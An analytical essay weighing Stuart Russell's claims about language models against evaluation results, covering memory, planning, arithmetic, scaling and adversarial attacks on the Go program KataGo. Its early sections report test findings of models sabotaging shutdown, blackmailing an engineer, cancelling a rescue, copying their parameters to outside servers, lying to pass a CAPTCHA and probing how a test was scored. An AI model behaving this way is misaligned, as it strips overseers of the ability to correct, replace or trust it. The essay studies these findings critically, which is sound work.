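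Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a blackmail test much like the one it later gave Sonnet 4.5. In the Opus 4 test, a fictional company was about to replace the model, and the engineer responsible was having an affair. In a more extreme scenario, models monitored emergency alerts and could cancel a rescue call for an executive trapped in a room without enough oxygen. The executive had planned to shut the model down.

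| Model | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Warning of a shutdown during maths problems | Sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs |
| xAI's Grok 4 | Similar warning | Sabotaged it in 92.6% of runs |
| Grok 4 | Explicit instruction to allow the shutdown | Sabotaged it in 72% |
| Grok 4 | Same instruction in the system prompt, where developers put their standing orders | Sabotaged it in 97% |
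| Claude Opus 4 | Imminent replacement, and evidence of an affair | Threatened to expose the affair in about 84% |
| Average of the models tested | Chance to cancel the executive's rescue | Cancelled it in about 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Same chance | Cancelled it in 94% |

These results aren't due to luck. For o3, 100 runs are enough to put the true rate in that test between about 70 and 86 per cent. It is harder to know what we can learn about ordinary use from such artificial tests.

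One objection to the Palisade test is that a model might keep working because it thinks the user wants the answers. This is plausible for o3 in the version with only a warning, but not for Grok 4, which disobeyed a direct and unambiguous instruction in 72 per cent of runs.

The blackmail test is more open to criticism. It gave Claude Opus 4 a motive and a means, and the model made threats when more conventional ways to avoid replacement weren't available. The 84 per cent figure therefore applies to that situation and isn't an estimate of how often a model in an office would threaten anybody. The scenario also resembles a thriller, in which a secret affair revealed early on will matter later, so on the role-play account a good predictor of stories would use the affair.

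An unrealistic test can also make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have avoided blackmail partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Such a test may therefore prompt one model to act out a drama and another to behave well. Either way, the measured rate is a poor guide to behaviour in real use.

It is also unclear what these models were preserving, a question Shanahan and colleagues raised in 2023. A chatbot trying to survive might protect the hardware it runs on, every copy in use, the single copy in the conversation, or a saved state that could be restarted later. In the Palisade test, the models kept one session going. Claude Opus 4 tried to avoid replacement, and in some runs it copied its parameters to outside servers when it believed that retraining would contradict its values. A person has one body, so the wish to stay alive normally covers all of these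 at once, but in a model they are separate behaviours, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

### Imitation or reward?

Russell attributes self-preservation in language models to their training on human text. Reinforcement learning could also produce it. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks strengthens any behaviour that helps it finish them, including getting round a shutdown. The model could then resist shutdown without any fear of death, like the coffee-fetching robot in Russell's *Human Compatible*.

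The Palisade results fit the coffee argument well. Both o3 and Grok 4 are reasoning models, which are produced by this kind of training, and they faced shutdown while they still had problems to solve. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also looks more like a product of reward than of imitation, since METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents' main goal was to understand how their test was scored.

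Another of Russell's examples has a similar explanation. He told the World Economic Forum that GPT-4 had been capable of "deliberate deception" when it needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out. GPT-4 told a worker it had hired that it had a visual impairment. But people had given GPT-4 the task of getting past the CAPTCHA, so the lie served their goal and can be explained without assuming that GPT-4 had absorbed a goal from text.

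Even training meant to make a model behave well can have this effect. Shanahan and colleagues cite experiments by Ethan Perez and others in which some forms of RLHF made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. Russell told ERR Novaator that chatbots flatter people because reinforcement learning teaches them to please the user, even with false answers.

Imitation still explains some things better than rewards do. A model must have learned from text that people fear the exposure of an affair, because rewards for solving maths problems wouldn't teach it that. Bing's remark about choosing its own survival also sounds like something from a film, and it is hard to see what task the remark would have helped with.

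The most likely answer is that both contribute. Text teaches a model what threatened people and fictional machines do, and reward makes it more persistent in getting what it is after. The published rates can't show how much each matters, but better experiments could:

- **Before and after reinforcement learning.** If imitation is the main cause, a model should already resist shutdown before this training begins. If reward is the main cause, resistance should grow as the training goes on.
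- **With the task finished.** A model that resists only in order to complete its work should stop resisting once the work is done. One that continues would be better evidence of a drive to survive for its own sake.
- **When shutdown helps.** Researchers could set a task that the model can complete only by letting itself be switched off. Here a drive to finish and a drive to survive would lead to opposite choices.

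### Do the tests support his claims from 2026?

By late 2026, Russell no longer described this as an assumption. At the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit, he said developers were in effect producing "imitation humans". According to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he said the people who wrote the training data want to be rich, stay alive, find a spouse and gain power, and that "the likely consequence of imitation learning" is that the resulting systems will want the same. He added, "We know for a fact that they have very strong self-preservation instinct", and cited a blackmail test. A second report of the talk, Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct*, says only that AI systems "may" be picking up this instinct.

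Russell told NDTV that people know about the instinct "by observation, and to some extent measurement". He added that the systems believe their own existence matters more than that of humans.

Several models resisted shutdown or replacement in tests, often at high rates. Russell had no comparable evidence in 2023, and he deserves credit for raising the possibility before these tests existed. But the tests measured behaviour in a few scenarios, and "instinct" implies a trait that all these systems have by nature.

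The differences between models count against that. News Ghana reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 consistently accepted replacement, while other models even cancelled the rescue. All these models learned from huge collections of human writing, so if imitation alone gave them a strong instinct for self-preservation, they should behave more alike. Later training evidently makes a large difference, although it may hide the tendency in some models rather than remove it. These results contradict The New World's report of Russell's remarks in Munich, which says that AI "invariably" behaves badly when testers give it a reason to.

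His claim about what the systems believe goes further beyond the evidence. When a model cancels a rescue in a fictional company, that shows how it acts in that scenario, but not that it has a settled belief about the worth of human lives.

Russell's larger scenario requires more than any of these tests found. In Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, he imagines AI systems shutting down American air traffic control for several weeks. When governments try to take the systems offline, they take over the internet, which people can't switch off without losing tens of trillions of dollars and perhaps millions of lives. For this to happen, models would have to keep the same goal over a long period, and many copies would have to work together. The modes Russell described in 2023 came and went with the conversation. That year he told the World Economic Forum that he wasn't too concerned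 about GPT-4 going rogue, partly because it was probably bad at long-term planning.

Russell had made a broader claim in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that training LLMs on vast amounts of text is "intrinsically unsafe" and that "no amount of papering over that problem is really going to fix it" (Mint, 2026). He had similarly told the Senate in 2023 that he saw no obvious way to fix the problem without giving up on LLMs in their present form as a route to AGI.

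There is a good case for a weaker version of the claim. Training a model to predict human text does not specifically train it to serve people's interests, and later training has reduced bad behaviour without eliminating it. But "intrinsically" means that no later training could make such a model safe, and nobody has shown that.

The word also makes text seem more to blame than it is. The coffee-fetching robot has a reason to resist shutdown even though it learns nothing from human writing.

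## Can a language model remember, deliberate and plan?

An AI system that held off governments for several weeks, as in Russell's air traffic scenario, would have to remember its goal and plan ahead. In July 2023 he doubted that LLMs could do either well. Russell listed four weaknesses for the Senate subcommittee:

- LLMs have no memory except the text in the context window, which makes them "unsuited for an extended existence".
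- They can't deliberate for long before producing output, because they produce it after passing the input through a fixed number of layers.
- As a result, they have difficulty devising complex plans.
- They can't do multi-digit addition correctly, despite millions of examples in their training data and hundreds of full explanations of the method.

He used the first three to argue that LLMs are not AGI by themselves. He cited addition as evidence for a separate doubt about whether they generalise well from examples.

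### Memory

A model's parameters hold a great deal of information from training, but in normal use they don't change afterwards. Anything the model learns from a user has to stay in the context window. The network can reuse what it computed for earlier words, but all of that came from the text, so clearing the text erases it too. Russell's description was accurate in 2023. ChatGPT 3.5's window held 3,000 words, about twenty minutes of speech, so it would lose the beginning of a longer conversation.

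Context windows have grown a lot since then. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) puts modern models' windows at around 100,000 word-pieces or more, roughly eight hours of speech.

Developers have also added external memory. A program saves notes to a file or database and later copies the relevant ones back into the context window, as someone with amnesia might rely on a diary. This works only if the system saved the right information and can find it again.

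In principle, a language model needs no memory other than text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarises proofs that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer does this by recording the machine's state and tape in its own output, and the proofs assume no limit on how much it may write.

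So Russell's statement is still roughly true of the network, but his conclusion no longer follows. A system with saved notes can continue a project from one session to the next. It still doesn't learn as people do with practice, because reading a note that a method failed doesn't change the network's parameters.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

A model passes the text through its layers once to produce each word. Each layer works on every position in the text at the same time and can use only what the layers below it have computed. A model with L layers therefore performs about L steps in sequence for each word, whether the question is easy or hard. A longer prompt increases the work done within each step but not the number of steps.

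Some problems seem to need more steps than that. For example, take the number 3, square it, divide by 10,403 and keep the remainder, then do the same with the result. The sequence begins

3, 9, 81, 6,561, 9,510, 6,821

Each number depends on the one before. Anyone who notices that 10,403 is 101 × 103 can take a shortcut. But if the divisor is the product of two enormous primes that the solver doesn't know, nobody has found a way to reach the thousandth number without computing the 999 before it. A model with 100 layers that needs at least one layer for each squaring can't do more than 100 squarings in a single pass.

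The limit goes away if the model writes down each result, because the result becomes part of the input and the model starts again from its first layer. By writing T intermediate words, it can perform up to about L × T steps in sequence, so 1,000 words would give the 100-layer model up to 100,000 steps. In practice it gets fewer useful steps, because the final result of each pass has to fit into one word-piece, and a choice among 50,000 word-pieces carries less than 16 bits.

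Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) give a more cautious count of T steps in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They also trained small transformers on problems of this kind. A version of the squaring problem with numbers below 1,000 was difficult for the models without written steps, but a single-layer model could solve it with written steps. In another task, the models had to combine a list of instructions for rearranging five objects. Without written steps, their accuracy mostly stayed at about 20 per cent, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5.

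The instructions in the rearrangement task don't have to be processed one at a time. A circuit can merge them in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, so a list of 1,000 takes only ten rounds. A model with enough layers could in principle handle long lists in one pass. But if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length.

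### The formal results

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a limit on transformers that answer immediately. If the precision of such a transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and a number of components that grows at most polynomially with that length. Each component checks whether enough of its inputs are on to pass a threshold.

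If widely held conjectures are correct, many problems fall outside TC⁰, including solving systems of linear equations and the general form of AI planning. This seems to give Russell's claim about plans only limited support, because the limit applies only to exact solutions for sufficiently large inputs. A transformer might still solve the small cases that come up in practice. As far as anyone knows, ordinary computers can't solve the general planning problem efficiently either.

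In October 2023, three months after the testimony, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how much a transformer gains from writing out steps before it answers depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length, n.

| Written steps | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Solve only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Possibly slightly more, though they found no concrete reasoning problem where it would help |
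| About n | Follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the rearrangement of five objects |
| About n² | Tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Solve exactly the problems in P, those that a computer can solve in a time limited by some power of n |

The proofs about what a transformer can do assume a slightly idealised design. They show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model for the number of steps in the last row would probably be impractical.

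Written steps may also have to be numerous. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) contains a proof about applying a function repeatedly, as in going from a person to a birthplace and from there to a country. For a single layer, the minimum number of written steps grows in proportion to

√( n / (H × d × p) )

Here n is the number of items the function covers, H is the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between words), d is the length of the list of numbers for each word, and p is the precision of those numbers in bits. With 100 heads, lists of 10,000 numbers and 16-bit precision, the denominator is 16 million, so the result barely constrains a large model until n is far greater than that.

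Russell's argument about deliberation is correct for a single word but not for a whole answer. This was already known when he testified. Merrill and Sabharwal had pointed out in 2022 that their limit does not cover a model that can read its own previous output, as ChatGPT does when it produces text. Also in 2022, researchers had shown that models reason better when asked to work step by step.

But the models of the time used this ability badly. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024) reports tests of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini-Pro on two artificial tasks that combine several simpler ones. On one task, accuracy stayed at zero both with worked examples and with prompts to reason step by step, and results on the other were similar. Russell's claim was wrong about the design, but it described the products fairly well.

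### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Developers train such models on problems whose answers can be checked, which makes successful chains of thought more likely. The model thus learns to use written steps that it could always have produced. It can also write a longer sequence of steps for a harder problem, which is extended deliberation in the sense Russell said was missing.

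Recurrent depth, which GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses, lets a model take extra steps without writing anything, so even the number of layers may no longer be a firm limit.

How long can a model continue without a mistake? Hou and colleagues tested this in 2025 with tasks that repeat one simple operation, such as replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. They used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, with no access to calculators or other tools. If every step had the same independent chance of error, accuracy would fall steadily as the string grew. It actually stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed. Hou and colleagues describe the chance of getting all N steps right as

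exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1))

The error rate for a single step is β₀, and α measures how much the rate rises as the task gets longer. In an invented example where β₀ is 0.001 and α is 1, the model gets a 50-step task right 95 per cent of the time and a 100-step task right 90 per cent of the time. If α is 1.03, those figures fall to 81 and 15 per cent. Other formulas fit the data about as well, but all of them show the sudden drop.

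The length at which models got half the answers right ranged from 7 to 344 steps, depending on the model and the task. That is far less text than fits in a context window, so lack of space wasn't the main cause of the errors. Models from 2025 could deliberate for much longer than Russell had thought possible, but without outside checks they could still fail at simple work that took many steps.

### Why addition is a poor example

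At school, people add from right to left and carry as they go, which makes addition look sequential. But a circuit can work out all the carries at once. A column receives a carry if some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to exactly 9. In symbols, with columns numbered from the right,

cᵢ = OR over all j < i of ( gⱼ AND pⱼ₊₁ AND … AND pᵢ₋₁ )

Here cᵢ means that column i receives a carry, gⱼ means that column j adds up to at least 10, and pₖ means that column k adds up to exactly 9.

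In 2,547 + 3,455, the units add up to 12, the tens to 9, the hundreds to 9 and the thousands to 5. The carry from the units turns each 9 into a 10, so it reaches the thousands and the answer is 6,002. A circuit can add every column in one step, check every possible source of a carry in the next two, and then write all the digits. Longer numbers need more components but no more steps. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) sets out a parallel method of this kind. Even adding n numbers of n binary digits each is in TC⁰, as Li and colleagues note.

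A model that fails at addition therefore has enough layers for the task, but it may have learned a poor method or been given the numbers in an awkward form.

Russell's claim was also too broad when he made it. Two months earlier, Liu and Low (2023) had written in *Goat* that GPT-4 "excels in generating direct answers for large-number addition and subtraction", though it struggled to multiply and divide large numbers. Liu and Low further trained LLaMA, an open model from Meta, on about a million arithmetic examples. It then added numbers of up to 16 digits almost perfectly without writing any steps. Other open models with the same training couldn't match it. Liu and Low think the main reason is that LLaMA receives every digit separately, while many models receive digits in uneven groups.

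The order in which a model writes the digits of its answer also matters. In experiments in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), models trained to write the units first could handle longer runs of carries than they had seen in training. Models that wrote the digits in the usual order could not, even though both kinds of model had markers showing which digits belonged together.

Later models still made mistakes. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave several models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Every model without a code tool fell well below 100 per cent accuracy as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

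The researchers could explain most of the errors. In some, the model had shifted one number sideways before adding. In others, it had carried when a column came to 9 or failed to carry when one came to 10. These mistakes accounted for 88 per cent of Claude's errors, 63 per cent of GPT-5's and 92 per cent of Gemini's.

The shifts seem to come partly from how the models receive numbers. GPT-5 gets a long number in groups of three digits, with any one or two leftover digits at the end. So 1,234,567 arrives as 123, 456 and 7, and the model has to work out that 123 means 1,230,000. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end.

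The carrying errors look more like random slips. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, it gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A random 100-digit sum has about 19 borderline carries, so a model that gets 1 per cent of them wrong would then get only about 83 per cent of such sums right.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. Its remaining errors came from not using the program or miscopying its result. The networks of 2025 therefore still had this weakness, but it mattered little in a system that could run code.

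Still, Russell had a point about generalisation. A person who understands addition can apply the same method to 20 digits or 50, but these models had learned less general methods, like the two-part one Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for 36 + 59. A model that gets long sums wrong may still be able to do harder mathematics. Google and OpenAI models won medals at international mathematics competitions while leading models still made such errors.

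### From Auto-GPT to tasks that take people hours

Russell told the World Economic Forum that many people were already trying to fix the planning weakness in 2023. They were connecting a model to another copy of itself, or using the conversation to store a plan as the model built it. In his testimony he mentioned Auto-GPT, a project that turned GPT-4 into a system that could carry out multi-step activities without waiting for a person.

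Auto-GPT, an early example of agent software, gives a model a goal and asks it for the next action. The software then carries out the action, for instance by running code, adds the result to the model's context and asks again. The model can revise the plan when something goes wrong, so it doesn't have to foresee everything.

Agent software can also divide a long task into short ones. Hou and colleagues tried this on a quantum physics task that involves multiplying strings of symbols. The length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro got half the answers right rose from about 80 symbols to 136 when they split each problem in two, and to 155 when they split it in three. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less under the strictest scoring, because it often made mistakes when putting the pieces back together.

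The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests which ones a model can complete. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than how long the model runs.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
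|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (tested March 2026) | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the last two from its later measurements. The figures are approximate. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). In May it wrote in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. It published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but didn't regard them as robust. These errors are small compared with the change since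 GPT-4, whose horizon was about one two-hundredth of Claude Opus 4.6's.

A 50 per cent success rate is too low for most work, so METR also calculates an 80 per cent horizon, which is much shorter. If a model had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80 per cent horizon of just under 4 hours and a 99 per cent horizon of about 10 minutes. The gap is wider if the model also fails some short tasks. The 80 per cent horizon is also growing quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated that it doubles every 4.2 months.

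Russell was right about GPT-4, which could handle only tasks that take a person a few minutes, and these leave little room for a complex plan. His claim no longer holds for the best systems. They can finish most software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, which requires choosing an approach, keeping track of it and changing it when it fails. The evidence is weaker for projects that take months, or for work that is hard to check.

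### Do the later systems refute him?

Russell expected these weaknesses to shrink. Right after listing them, he warned the senators against complacency, because many research groups were looking for ways to overcome or get round them. One of his examples was the Gemini project, in which Google hoped to combine language models with ideas from reinforcement learning, as reasoning models do.

He also quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying, "I think we know what's missing: things like planning and reasoning and memory". Hassabis thought the chatbots of 2023 might look trivial in a couple of years. This was a good forecast, since by August 2025 METR's figure for GPT-5 was about 60 times its figure for GPT-4.

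External memory and agent software fit Russell's view that a language model is one piece of a larger system. They are ordinary programs around the network, and without them the network would be much less able to carry on a long project. Reasoning models fit his view less well, because most of them use the same kind of network as before and differ mainly in training. Russell thinks they call for only a small update to his textbook. If such a modest change could let models deliberate at length, the fixed number of layers was never strong evidence that LLMs needed a separate piece to do so.

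The progress also weakens Russell's 2023 reassurance about GPT-4 going rogue, which he based partly on its poor planning. OpenAI's agents kept up their attack on Hugging Face for three days.

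## Is making language models bigger enough for general intelligence?

In July 2023 Russell told the Senate subcommittee that LLMs are "probably a piece of the AGI puzzle". He said nobody yet knew the shape of the piece or which other pieces were missing. He thought more data and computing power alone were unlikely to lead to AGI.

Russell compared LLMs to a page torn from a book, which displays intelligent words only because an intelligent person wrote them. He thought LLMs do more than the page does, and he wasn't calling them a dead end, but he thought nobody could say where they lie between the page and an intelligent human. An answer that looks original might be a blend of similar answers in the training text. Expert opinion was just as uncertain. A Microsoft team saw "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in GPT-4, while other researchers had dismissed LLMs as "stochastic parrots".

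Russell's definition of AGI makes his claim easier to defend. If AGI must match people in every relevant dimension, a single lasting weakness is enough to disqualify a system.

### Why he doubted that scale was enough

Scaling means training a larger network on more text with more computing power. Companies were willing to pay for it because its effect on next-word prediction is regular. To a good approximation, a model's average prediction error is

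error = floor + k × C^(−a)

Here C is the computing power used in training, and k and a are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. The floor is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. In an invented example where a = 0.05, ten times as much computing power removes about 11 per cent of the avoidable error, and halving that error takes about a million times as much. Russell cited an estimate by the investor Ian Hogarth that computing budgets for the largest projects had grown 100-million-fold since 2012. In this example, growth on that scale would remove about 60 per cent of the avoidable error.

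The formula describes how well a model predicts text. Nobody can work out from it which abilities the model will gain as its prediction error falls, so it doesn't settle whether scaling leads to AGI.

Relying on bigger models also assumes that developers have enough text. Russell pointed to reports that they were running out of high-quality text, but he gave no figures. This is the weakest of his reasons, because developers can train models on other things, such as the problems with computer-checkable answers that they use for reasoning models.

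His main example was LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves from more than a billion light years away. People could build it because they had hundreds of years of physics to draw on. Russell said there was "not even the beginning of an idea" of how LLMs could manage something similar.

The comparison is a little unfair, since no single person could have built LIGO either. A fairer comparison would be between the scientific community and a great many models with laboratories, money and decades to work. But the example does show something missing from next-word prediction. Physicists test ideas, keep the ones that pass and use them to design the next instrument, whereas an LLM's parameters normally stay the same after training, whatever it reads or discovers.

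Russell listed three conceptual breakthroughs that AGI still needed:

1. A design that necessarily gives a system a consistent internal world model, so that it is more than a text predictor.
2. A truly cumulative approach to learning and discovery.
3. A way for systems to plan and manage their activity over long periods.

He said researchers already had core ideas in all three areas, mostly from outside deep learning, but hadn't combined them and still lacked key parts. Since then, developers have made the clearest progress on long-term activity.

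### Do language models have a model of the world?

A world model is a stored description of how things are, which a system can consult to answer questions. Someone who knows roughly how big elephants and cats are will answer consistently when asked which is bigger, however the question is worded. Russell said there was evidence that ChatGPT wasn't consulting anything like a world model. In December 2022 it had answered that an elephant is bigger than a cat, and then that neither is bigger than the other.

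Russell also cited hallucinations. A medical researcher asked ChatGPT how common harmful reactions to opioids are, and it made several numerical claims with four references. Three of the references didn't support the claims and the fourth didn't exist. When the researcher pressed it, ChatGPT wrote that "upon further investigation" the article might not exist. It had no internet access at the time and couldn't have investigated, so Russell concluded that this reply was probably made up too.

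He called this evidence anecdotal because nobody understands how ChatGPT works internally. This caveat doesn't go far enough, because if nobody knows what is inside an LLM, nobody knows that it lacks a world model. All of Russell's evidence was about behaviour, and the same behaviour can have different causes.

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model knows that elephants are bigger than cats and gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. If a user asks twice, the two answers will disagree in 9.5 per cent of cases (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). One contradiction is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. A high rate of contradiction across many questions and wordings would be much better evidence.

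Researchers can now look for a world model more directly. In Anthropic's France-to-China swap, a single replacement changed several of Claude's answers. This suggests that Claude has something like a small world model, at least for facts about countries, because separately memorised sentences about France shouldn't have changed together. The researchers used much newer models than the ChatGPT of 2022, so Russell may still have been right about that system.

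A model can have some coherent representations without being consistent overall. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described one method of addition while using another. A model with an otherwise good picture of the world can also invent facts when it treats a familiar name as a subject it has information about, so hallucinations don't prove that a world model is missing.

None of this gives Russell the design he asked for, one that *necessarily* produces a consistent world model. But that is a demanding condition for AGI, because people hold contradictory beliefs and his own definition only requires machines to match people. The condition makes more sense for safety, where a guarantee matters more than good average performance.

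### The Go experiment

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) gave Russell better evidence that strong performance can hide a gap in what a system has learned. Russell was a co-author and mainly gave guidance and feedback. The researchers attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained an attacking program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

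The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo didn't look ahead. The researchers then added a rule against passing early, and it lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second attacker against the version with the new rule, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent. It often does not predict a loss until one move before the capture.

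The attacker plays badly and loses to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Russell told the Senate that an "average human player" could beat such programs, but the paper claims this only for human experts.

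KataGo's developer began training it on ring positions in December 2022, and the original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further, and it started winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In one, they put KataGo through nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker learned to beat KataGo.

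The table shows how often attackers won. "Search" is the number of steps KataGo spent looking ahead before each move. Tseng and colleagues consider 64 steps enough for superhuman play.

| KataGo version | Attack | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
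| December 2023, more of the same training | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more of the same training | KataGo gives away two stones and can't legally recapture | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on the two attacks above | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

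The 72 per cent figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent. More computing power during play helped, but not enough, and at that level of search KataGo would need more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a different design, and the program was still vulnerable to ring attacks. They think the most likely remaining cause is training by self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore such positions.

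Wang and colleagues partly located the weakness. They compared KataGo's internal activity on a ring position with its activity on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25 but differed strongly in a few parts of layer 26. Training on ring positions changed those same parts.

According to Tseng and colleagues, Go should be an unusually easy place to make AI robust, because Go programs are far better than people on average, an opponent can make only a limited set of moves, and the game is adversarial by nature. An LLM, by contrast, has to deal with any text a user can write. If superhuman average performance didn't remove a simple blind spot in Go, we can't assume that it will in language.

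But LLMs learn from human writing rather than self-play, so this cause may not apply to them. A user can also explain a trap to a chatbot in words, while KataGo needs many training examples. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an LLM has comparable gaps in its knowledge, or that scaling can't fill them. It is better evidence about reliability under attack than about the limits of LLMs' intelligence.

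KataGo's weakness to the ring trap also illustrates Russell's point about cumulative learning. Amateurs can easily learn to avoid the trap, but KataGo can lose to it repeatedly because its parameters don't change as it plays.

### Results to late 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a test published by the ARC Prize Foundation, puts systems in unfamiliar interactive environments and requires them to work out what to do. Humans can solve all of the environments. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was Claude Opus 4.6's 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

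GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026). On the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which manages the context window with features that OpenAI designed. The foundation considers the lower score the fair one for comparing Astra with other models, and says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

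Progress in mathematics was just as fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. By September 2026 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set in between and reduced it from 50 problems to 43 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, June 2026), but the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

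On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many include proofs written for Lean, a program that checks every step. A Lean proof is strong evidence that the reasoning is valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that the release includes a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects, which hadn't followed the standard procedure.

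According to Mint, Russell said at the Hindustan Times summit that an OpenAI tool had solved 400 of the 4,000 most important problems in mathematics in a few days. That claim was too confident unless he was counting only results with checked proofs, because a manuscript alone doesn't confirm a solution.

In November 2026 he told NDTV that AI systems "are already better mathematicians than all the math professors". The results make this plausible for well-defined problems. Professors also decide which questions are worth asking and develop theories that others use, and neither FrontierMath nor a count of manuscripts measures those abilities.

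Mathematics also suits these systems about as well as any subject, because a computer can easily check many answers and nobody has to build an instrument. Even spectacular results in mathematics therefore don't meet the LIGO challenge.

### Did these results come from scaling?

Both ARC-AGI-3 tests used the same model, Astra, so the 37-point gap between the scores came from the software around it. This fits Russell's view of an LLM as one piece of a larger system.

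The rise over time is harder to explain. Part of it probably comes from new training methods and from having models write out intermediate steps. Writing out steps overcomes a limit on immediate answers that, as far as anyone knows, adding parameters can't remove.

Companies also spent far more on computing over the same period. Rajan Anandan, the investor who interviewed Russell at the summit, put the industry's capital spending at a trillion dollars a year. No public experiment separates the effects of this spending from those of new training methods.

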